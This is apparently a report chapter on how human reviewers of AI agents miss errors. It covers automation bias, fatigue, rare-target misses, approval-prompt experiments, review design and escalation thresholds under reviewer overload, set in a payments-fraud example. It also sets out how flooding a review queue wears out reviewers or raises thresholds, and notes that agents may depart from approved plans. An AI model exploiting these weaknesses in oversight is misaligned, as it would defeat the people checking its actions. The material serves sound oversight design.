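Reviewers can miss errors for several reasons, which need different remedies. They may approve a decision out of habit, because it is late in the day, or because the agent sounded sure of itself. They also tend to overlook rare problems, even when they are trying to find them.

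### Habit and tiredness

Someone reviewing the fast filter's alerts sees about 45 harmless payments, all of which should be approved, for each harmful one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study of warnings in hospital software, describes how dismissing false alerts can become automatic, leading clinicians to dismiss true ones too. Even a well-rested reviewer can do this.

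Tiredness depends on the day's workload and goes away with rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and wards with many alerts probably differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the alerts may not have caused the whole difference.

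Habit and tiredness are hard to separate in records like these, because alerts and working hours add up together. The payments company could get some idea by comparing Monday mornings with Friday afternoons. If its reviewers catch more on Monday, they need breaks or shorter shifts. If they catch just as little on Monday, rest won't help much, and the company should work on reducing false alarms.

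### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* alongside anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far an agent can sway experts. They gave 50 professional analysts data from a fictional farm cooperative and asked whether it should expand or end an advice programme for farms. The analysts worked with Claude Code and had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity. Each choice had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions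 to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. When the researchers later asked for justifications, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

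Both options in this experiment were reasonable, so the 86% measures the agent's influence rather than the analysts' errors. The analysts also had some reason to follow the agent. According to 凤凰网科技, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The sample was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

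Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) contrasts the result with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. This assumption matters especially for real dilemmas, which go to a person because that person has the authority to decide. If the treasurer nearly always picks the supplier the agent favored, the agent is in effect making the decision.

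In an ordinary escalation, the reviewer sees a payment that the agent has proposed and the guard has flagged. The reviewer will release fraudulent payments if they trust the agent too much and delay payments to honest suppliers if they trust the guard too much.

### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target and varied the share of images that contained one. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

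The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which uses two measures to describe a searcher. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well they can tell targets from other items, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence they need before reporting a target. In the standard model, the searcher finds a fraction Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) of targets and wrongly reports a fraction Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*) of harmless items, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

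A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of frauds and wrongly refuses 16% of honest payments. If the criterion rises to 1 but the reviewer's ability to recognise fraud stays the same, the reviewer catches only 50% of frauds and wrongly refuses 2.3% of honest payments.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted toward "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, since larger studies found smaller shifts, which can happen when journals leave out weaker results.

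The shift makes sense for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible, because if 98 cases in 100 are harmless, "harmless" is a good guess. But the payments company loses far more from a missed fraud than from a needless phone call, so it wants reviewers to be more suspicious than the odds alone would make them.

Telling people after every case whether they were right made the shift larger. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some experiments, researchers reversed this expectation by exaggerating how many targets people had missed. A company shouldn't deceive its reviewers like that, but it can tell them about every fraud they missed instead of confirming each harmless case they cleared.

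A newer experiment suggests that mind wandering is another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare targets.

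The two explanations may both be right. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller criterion shifts without it, so wandering attention could have had a larger effect in the Dewis study. Shorter sessions and more varied work should help if reviewers' minds wander, but if reviewers have stopped expecting fraud, they need to see it more often.

This gives the company another reason to prefer the two-stage guard. Far more of its alerts are real, so reviewers will find real problems often enough to keep looking. Better precision therefore probably raises *h* in the cost rule.

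Reviewers can still miss unusual harms when the overall rate is healthy. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see forged invoices every day may still overlook a rare case of an employee creating a fake supplier.

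### Why a high override rate proves little

Hospitals have collected data on ignored warnings since at least 2000. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the software displays an alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), reported a rate of 90%.

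Many of these overrides are correct. If only one alert in five deserves action, a perfect doctor will override 80% of them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Even in this group, the researchers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

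The share of alert overrides judged appropriate varies widely. In the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), it ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Each study used its own criteria, which may explain part of the spread. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, only five of which measured what happened to patients.

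Suppose the payments company's reviewers approve 97% of the alerts they see. With the fast filter, that rate would be close to ideal, because 97.8% of its alerts are harmless. With the two-stage guard, it would be far too high. Reviewers would refuse about two of the day's 57 alerts, so at least 15 of the 17 harmful payments would go through. To find out whether its reviewers are approving harmful payments, the company has to check a sample of approvals against what really happened.

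### One dangerous command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click through without looking. As with the drug alerts, it could also mean that nearly all the commands are safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

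The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the danger, so we can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
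| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than by the classifier alone. Testers did no better on the commands the classifier missed, catching about 5% of them.

The first column is more worrying for an escalation trigger. If the classifier had sent its 937 alerts to these testers instead of blocking the commands, and the testers had answered as they did, they would have stopped 137 commands and allowed 800. Sending an alert to an inattentive person can be much worse than letting the classifier block the action. However, the testers did not know that the classifier had flagged anything, and someone who knows that 29% of the alerts in a queue are real has more reason to read them.

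The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met just one dangerous command, so this compares different people at different points. Testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which would explain part of the drop. Habit and tiredness would both produce such a drop, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

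Several things limit how far the 13.6% applies to other companies. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the post doesn't compare how many safe commands each side refused. Still, the gap in catch rates is large enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse it for commands like these.

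Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

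### A game with many threats

People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The data cover 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, about ten per play. Around 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

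The gap between the game and Anthropic's test is widest for obvious dangers. Players missed only 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands. Players knew to look for threats and met several in every round, while the testers met one in a whole session, without warning. This fits the research on rare targets, although the players were also volunteers, many of them probably programmers who found the game through the forum Hacker News.

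Catching more threats also meant refusing more safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. Some players blocked everything, while 7% approved every command they saw.

Players improved over the first few commands, then got worse toward the end. Wauters suggests that they may have been tired or running out of time, but a game of ten decisions is probably too short to tire them much.

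The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. Its name sounds harmless, but in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the approval prompt, showed what the script did, and 64.7% of players approved it anyway. Players missed the three threats disguised this way 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code.

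### What the reviewer sees

Those players had the evidence on their screens, but the prompt was about a command with an uninformative name. Jarmak (2026) argues more generally in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers can seem ineffective when the interface has hidden what they need. A company whose reviewers miss frauds should therefore examine the review request before blaming the reviewers.

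Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This shows that the same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny will read and object to something larger. They may reject a plan because they want the job done differently, though, so the figure doesn't mean they would catch 39% of dangers.

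A plan can also reveal a danger that no single step does. Suppose the payments agent updates a supplier's bank details on Monday and pays an invoice on Thursday. On its own, Thursday's payment looks routine because it goes to the account on file. If the request shows both steps, the reviewer can see that the bank details changed three days before the payment.

But an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan should therefore authorize only the steps it lists, and the guard should check each payment against those steps. The reviewer also has to see the whole group of irreversible actions before any of them runs.

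If people lean toward the first answer they see, the request should show the evidence first and hold back the agent's answer until the reviewer has given one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own view first, which also leaves a record of how often the agent changed it. 凤凰网科技 reported a similar suggestion from the trial with the 50 analysts, along with an alternative in which agents present the strongest case for each side. That alternative suits dilemmas such as choosing which supplier to pay late. It makes less sense for a forged invoice, because a strong case for paying would help the forger.

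Reviewers may not welcome the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues point to early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on the machine.

Precise questions make it clear what reviewers need to check. "Approve this payment?" leaves them to work out what might be wrong, but someone asked "Has the supplier confirmed the new account by phone?" can't honestly answer yes without having made the call. A precise question also reveals which facts are missing from the screen. In Wauters's game, players split almost evenly over a command that displays a settings file, because the file is harmless for some programmers and contains passwords for others. A better prompt would have been "Does this file contain any passwords?"

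Narrow questions can cause reviewers to miss other problems. A reviewer who checks only the phone call, for example, may not notice that the invoice is also a duplicate. The request should let the reviewer refuse for another reason.

Hospital software often asks doctors why they are overriding an alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common answers, such as "will monitor", reveal little about whether the doctor considered the warning. A menu of reasons can become one more thing to click through. When reviewers write their own reasons, they may repeat the AI's, as most of the 50 analysts did when they justified their choices with the agent's arguments. It is better to ask for a fact that the reviewer could get only by checking, such as the name of the person who answered the phone.

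For the $14,200 transfer, the whole request might look like this.

| Part of the request | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Why the case was stopped | The account number is new, and the request to change it came by email |
| Evidence | The old account, the new account, the invoice and the sender's full email address |
| Question | Has the supplier confirmed the new account on the phone number already on file? |
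| Required answer | Yes or no, whom the reviewer spoke to, and any other reason to refuse |
| Shown after the answer | The agent's recommendation and the guard's score |

The reviewer's answer must also control the payment. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that can stop an action from an advisory review, which may record a refusal but leave the action possible. Even the best-designed request would be useless if the agent could still send the money through another channel after the reviewer said no.

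The evidence for each of these changes is weaker than the evidence for the problem. For instance, the hospital studies of required justifications each covered a single site. The company would have to test its own version, ideally by giving half its reviewers the new request and comparing how many frauds each group catches.

### Losing the skill to review

A better request helps only if the person reading it can recognise a bad payment. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation, which argues that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet must take over in the rare and difficult cases that demand the most skill.

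In their view, agents make this worse by producing long, fast-changing records of their actions and asking the user to approve steps along the way. The user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's work, and falls back on shortcuts such as trusting code that passes its tests. Over time, people who rarely do the work themselves lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it.

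Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers use approvals as a sign of quality when they train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training can reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval more likely, even if no developer intends this. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't show that it has happened to a particular model.

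One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but note that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and don't reduce the fatigue of a reviewer who has been working for six hours. A third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need oversight. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training AI on approvals from exhausted reviewers is a poor way to build one.

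The evidence that skills decline is too weak to fully support the argument. Much of it comes from developers' own accounts and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, rather than from studies of people who review agents as their job over several years. Still, *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion about skill decline and cites loss of expertise even in safety-critical work. The analysts' far lower rate of serious errors with Claude Code doesn't rule out a decline, because a tool can improve someone's work today while leaving them less able to do it unaided.

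At the payments company, the accountants who now review the agent learned to spot duplicates from matching invoices by hand. Their successors may only ever have approved the agent's matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. They also recommend that nobody review actions they benefit from, so a manager with a target for paying invoices quickly shouldn't release the $14,200.

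Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of failing attention, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. Planted errors can test attention more directly. But they acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can simply leave the window open longer.

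### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. It requires the makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

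An approval button lets reviewers override the system but does little to help them meet their duty to stay alert to automation bias. Their alertness depends on workload, training and how the system presents its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules requiring this kind of oversight rarely consider whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* adds that effective oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed, and that providing it can cancel out much of the benefit of using an autonomous agent.

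As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company's deadline therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal and on the kind of system it runs. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

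## Matching escalations to reviewers' time

The payments company's reviewers can carefully judge 150 cases a day. A needless escalation takes a few minutes of their time, and on a busy day that may leave less time for a case that matters. The company therefore has to decide how to divide its reviewers' limited time among cases.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. At 150 cases in an eight-hour day, the payments team spends 3.2 minutes on each. If it tried to read all 867 of the fast filter's alerts, it would have 33 seconds for each. There is some evidence from patent offices that reviewers make worse decisions when they have less time. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to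 be valid.

### When more review lets more harm through

Turan simulated a reviewer who gets worse as the day's cases pile up. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* cases. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each extra case until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the *n*th case, the chance is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

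If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th case, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. If the guard's threshold is high, some run without review. If the threshold is low, the guard sends so many cases that the reviewer gets tired and approves dangerous ones. Turan tried a range of thresholds on the 125 coding actions and counted both kinds of miss.

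| Capacity *C* | Share escalated under the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through under the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best threshold escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity to 50 helped slightly more than using the best threshold, reducing the share let through to 39% with every action still escalated.

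No people took part in this simulation, and Turan says the shape of the result comes from assuming that reviewers tire. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary work either, because about two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, the guard was poor at telling them from safe ones, and the simulated reviewer started out perfect. Assuming that reviewers tire is reasonable, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also found that, among reviewers of agent-written code whose approval rates changed noticeably, most had begun approving more. A company would need to know where the decline starts for its own staff, which Turan leaves to a future study with real reviewers.

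The same formula can roughly estimate how overload would affect the payments company. Suppose the whole team behaves like one reviewer with a capacity of 150. If it tried to read all 867 alerts from the fast filter, it would catch about seven of the 19 harmful payments among them. It would catch all 17 in the two-stage guard's 57 alerts, because 57 alerts are too few for its attention to decline.

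### How long a case waits

A team can have enough time for all its cases and still keep suppliers waiting, because alerts arrive in clusters and some take longer than others. The simplest queueing model treats the team as a single server, with cases arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time. If the team can handle 150 cases in a 480-minute day and *n* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 480/(150 − *n*) minutes.

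| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 57 | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 10 minutes |
| 140 | 48 minutes |
| 149 | 8 hours |
| More than 150 | No stable average |

Delays grow slowly at first and then very quickly. Going from 57 cases a day to 100 adds about five minutes, while going from 140 to 149 adds more than seven hours. Above 150, the backlog grows without limit. At 160 cases a day, ten more are left over each evening, so after 20 working days the team has 200 cases waiting.

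A real team can work on several cases at once, unlike a single server. If five people each need 16 minutes per case, a decision takes about 16 minutes at 57 arrivals a day and 56 minutes at 140. Whether it is modeled as one server or five, a team that is only 93% busy will keep people waiting for most of an hour.

Brief overloads are less serious. Suppose alerts triple from the usual 57 to 171 on the last day of the month. The reviewers finish 150 and leave 21 for the next morning, when they can easily clear them along with that day's 57. So a company whose payments can wait a day needs more reviewers than the long-run average requires, but not enough to keep up with its busiest afternoon.

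### Four ways to ration review

When there are more cases than reviewers can handle, the company can choose among them in several ways.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Escalate every case above the same risk score | Too many cases on busy days, idle reviewers on quiet ones |
| Daily quota | Stop escalating after 150 cases | Little protection once the quota is full |
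| Ranking by expected benefit | Review the cases where a person is likely to prevent the most loss | Needs good estimates and a set of cases to compare |
| Threshold that rises with the backlog | Escalate only riskier cases as the queue grows | Less protection on busy days |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to explain and test. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, explain why it works badly on social media, where the number of posts and the number of available reviewers both vary. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month. A fixed threshold causes long delays at busy times and leaves reviewers idle at quiet times, when they could be catching more of the platform's mistakes.

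A daily quota limits reviewers' workload, but payments flagged after it is full go unreviewed. If the payments company uses up its 150 reviews by two o'clock, a fraudster who learns this can send an invoice at three. The company could instead hold every flagged payment until the evening and review the 150 most important, but this would delay all of them.

If the company ranks cases' importance by the guard's uncertainty, it can waste time on cases where the reviewer has no more information than the guard. Suppose a $500 payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, but the reviewer has only the same documents as the guard and would catch 10% of such frauds. Reviewing it would save $5 on average. A $14,200 payment has only a 2% chance of being fraudulent, but a phone call would expose 90% of such frauds, so reviewing it would save about $256 on average. The larger payment should be reviewed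 first, although ranking by uncertainty would put it second.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) formalises this idea. Shah and colleagues start with the action the model would take alone, then estimate how much better another action might look after hearing from the reviewer. A review has value only if something the reviewer might say would change the action. If the company would refuse a payment whatever the reviewer said, even a very knowledgeable reviewer adds nothing.

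They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions. They used each ranking method to choose which X-rays a radiologist would review, and scored it by the average improvement over using the model alone. A correct decision normally earned one point. They raised this to five points for correctly finding disease when they wanted missed disease to be the worse error, and to five for correctly ruling it out when they wanted false alarms to be worse. These are the results when radiologists reviewed 20% of the cases.

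| Costs | Ranked by expected benefit | Ranked by closeness to the decision threshold | Ranked by model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Missed disease five times as bad | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.149 |
| False alarm five times as bad | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

Ranking by expected benefit did best when both errors were equally bad, and it beat ranking by uncertainty at every review budget from 5% to 50%. When missing a disease was the worse error, a simpler rule that put cases near the decision threshold first did almost as well. In the last row, the radiologists could rarely change the decision, so no ranking helped much. A company without good data on its reviewers could start with the simpler rule and lose little, provided its threshold reflects how bad each error really is.

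The X-rays could all be compared at once, but the payments company doesn't know at ten o'clock which cases will arrive at three. It could rank cases in hourly batches. Alternatively, it could weigh the value of reviewing each new case against the burden of adding it to the queue, which would make the escalation threshold change over time.

### A threshold that rises with the backlog

The basic cost rule counts the reviewer's time but not the delay that one review causes for other cases. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add this delay. In their model, the system escalates a case if

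expected loss without review ≥ cost of the review + cost of the added delay.

If a review costs $5 and a mistake costs $500, the threshold for escalation stays at a 1% chance of harm while the queue is empty. If the queue is long enough that adding a case causes a total of $20 in delays for those behind it, the chance of harm has to be above 5%. The threshold rises as the backlog grows, so the trigger sends fewer new cases and the reviewers can catch up.

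Lykouris and Weng use a simpler version for social media. They estimate the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, and escalate a new post only if review could avoid a greater loss. This method doesn't require a forecast of how busy the next hour will be.

The threshold should also depend on how reliable the guard is. If fraudsters start using a new kind of forgery, the same risk score may correspond to twice the actual risk. Wang and Rachev show that the threshold should then fall, as long as the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion. Their model therefore sends people more cases when the guard becomes less reliable, which a company can't do without spare review capacity.

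In a simulated content-moderation system, this policy, which responds to both the backlog and changes in the guard's reliability, cost 55% less than a fixed threshold. That figure is somewhat suspect. The fixed threshold seems to have hardly used the reviewers, since the queue held only 0.22 cases on average and the severe error rate was about 41%. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 each would manage six. A better comparison is with a policy that responded only to the backlog. Responding to both cut the total cost by only about 4%, from 27.00 to 26.05, but reduced severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

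The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they tire and make more mistakes as the queue grows, that is another reason to send them fewer cases.

Reviewers may raise the threshold themselves if the company doesn't. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a reviewer glances at each piece of AI work, guesses how risky it is, and decides whether to check it properly. Because every minute of checking delays the cases waiting behind it, the reviewer checks fewer cases when the queue is long. The payments company would find this hard to detect, because its records would still show that a person had approved every payment. A threshold in the guard at least leaves a record of which payments nobody checked.

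### Matching cases to people

The discussion so far has treated the review team's time as a single pool. Two methods for learning to defer, DeCCaF and FALCON, use more information about the people on the team.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF. If one analyst is the best at everything, sending each case to the best person gives that analyst all the work. To avoid this, DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst, and the model alone, is to be right on each case. It then assigns a whole batch at once, seeking the best overall result within everyone's capacity. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst judged each case, and the company can change the capacities every day without retraining it.

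Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts. Across six combinations of alert rates and costs, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, and clearly beat the alternatives in five. In the sixth, it couldn't predict which analysts would be right, and did about as well as assigning cases at random. The researchers also warn that if the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate may look worse than a colleague's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

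DeCCaF treats an analyst as equally reliable all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, which counts the cases it has already sent to a person and assumes that people warm up and then tire. In one of the paper's example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% early in the session, and later falls toward 70%. FALCON learns by trial and error when to send a case to the person, with a penalty if it sends more or fewer cases than the company has allowed. The same hard case may therefore go to a person in the morning but stay with the AI late in the day.

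In image-classification tests with simulated people, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods. Averaged over different divisions of work between person and AI, it beat the best alternative by one to three percentage points on the four main datasets. On one dataset, with every method trained for the fatigue pattern being tested, its lead was about five points when the simulated people tired quickly and less than one when they hardly tired. FALCON also did best when the simulated people followed a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

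FALCON would need changes before a payments company could use it. It maximizes accuracy, which is a poor goal when so few payments are harmful, so the company would have to weight errors by their cost, as DeCCaF does. It would also need a rule for severe cases late in the day. If an agent is about to send $14,200 to a new account and the reviewer is tired, the system should find a fresh reviewer rather than let the agent proceed.

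### When a busy day lowers protection

If the threshold for review rises with the backlog, a $500 payment with a 4% chance of being harmful gets a review on a quiet day but goes through without one on a busy day. Skipping the review saves $25 in review and delay, at an expected loss of $20. That may be a sensible trade if busy days happen by chance, but a fraudster could create one by filling the queue with hundreds of clumsy fake invoices, then send a better forgery once the threshold has risen.

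Keeping the threshold fixed doesn't remove the danger, because the flood then wears out the reviewers. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the guard escalated 88% of the harmless actions, sending 50 of them gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded until the attacker sent about 100. By 250, its chance of success had reached 80%, the same ceiling as with the guard that escalated 88%. In this simulation, a more selective guard makes the attacker send more harmless actions but doesn't lower the attack's maximum chance of success. The simulation also assumes that the guard still escalates the malicious action.

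The other option is to reduce the work the system creates for reviewers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load goes over the limit, the company has to slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. The standard of review stays the same, so a busy day makes the system slower rather than less safe.

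If alerts rose to 300 a day across all the agent's work, the company would have to halve the agent's speed to get back to 150, and about 5,000 actions a day would wait, nearly all of them harmless. Pausing only the kind of action that is causing the alerts, such as payments to accounts added that week, would usually work better. Adding reviewers avoids the delay, but only if the company has already trained extra people.

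Wang and Rachev show that no escalation threshold will help if the cases a company must review to stay within its risk limit arrive faster than its reviewers can handle them. The company then has to add reviewers, reduce the number of cases or accept more risk than it said it would.

A mixture seems best for the payments company. The threshold can rise with the backlog for ordinary payments, where the cost of a mistake is small and known. Severe cases should always wait for approval, go to the front of the queue and have some reviewers' time reserved for them. A surge of invoices with new account numbers could still fill that part of the queue, but the result would be late payments rather than stolen money.

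### What happens while a case waits

Every escalation needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, lists the lack of one as a common mistake because it can leave an agent stalled indefinitely. It recommends a time limit, after which the case goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The safe default is whichever of waiting, acting or refusing would do the least harm.

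It is usually best to start by holding the action. If the $14,200 invoice isn't due for ten days, waiting a day does almost no harm. The time limit should therefore be based on the due date, leaving enough time for someone to make the phone call. A one-hour limit for every case would be simpler, but many more cases would exceed it on busy days. In the single-server model, almost no cases take more than an hour at 57 arrivals a day, but about 29% do at 140. Those cases would get the default action instead of a reviewer's decision.

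Sometimes the agent can take a reversible step in the meantime. It could prepare the payment without sending it, or pay the supplier's undisputed invoices to the old account. The company has to check that the step is reversible, since labelling a transfer "provisional" doesn't protect the company if the recipient can withdraw the money.

Passing the case to a second reviewer works well if the first is ill or in a meeting. It doesn't help if the whole team is overloaded, because the case only moves from one long queue to another. The second reviewer also needs the authority to decide, so a ransom demand can't go to an accountant just because the accountant is free.

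If no reviewer answers within the time limit, refusing is safer than approving for anything serious. If silence meant approval, a fraudster could get an invoice approved just by keeping the reviewers busy. After a refusal, the supplier should be able to resubmit the invoice, and the system should notify a person that the time ran out, so that an honest supplier doesn't go unpaid. For small amounts, approval can be reasonable, because the delay may cost more than the occasional mistake.

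| Case | While it waits | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 refund that may be a duplicate | Hold for a few hours | Pay it and include it in a later check |
| A $500 payment to a known account | Hold until shortly before it is due | Pass to a second reviewer, then refuse |
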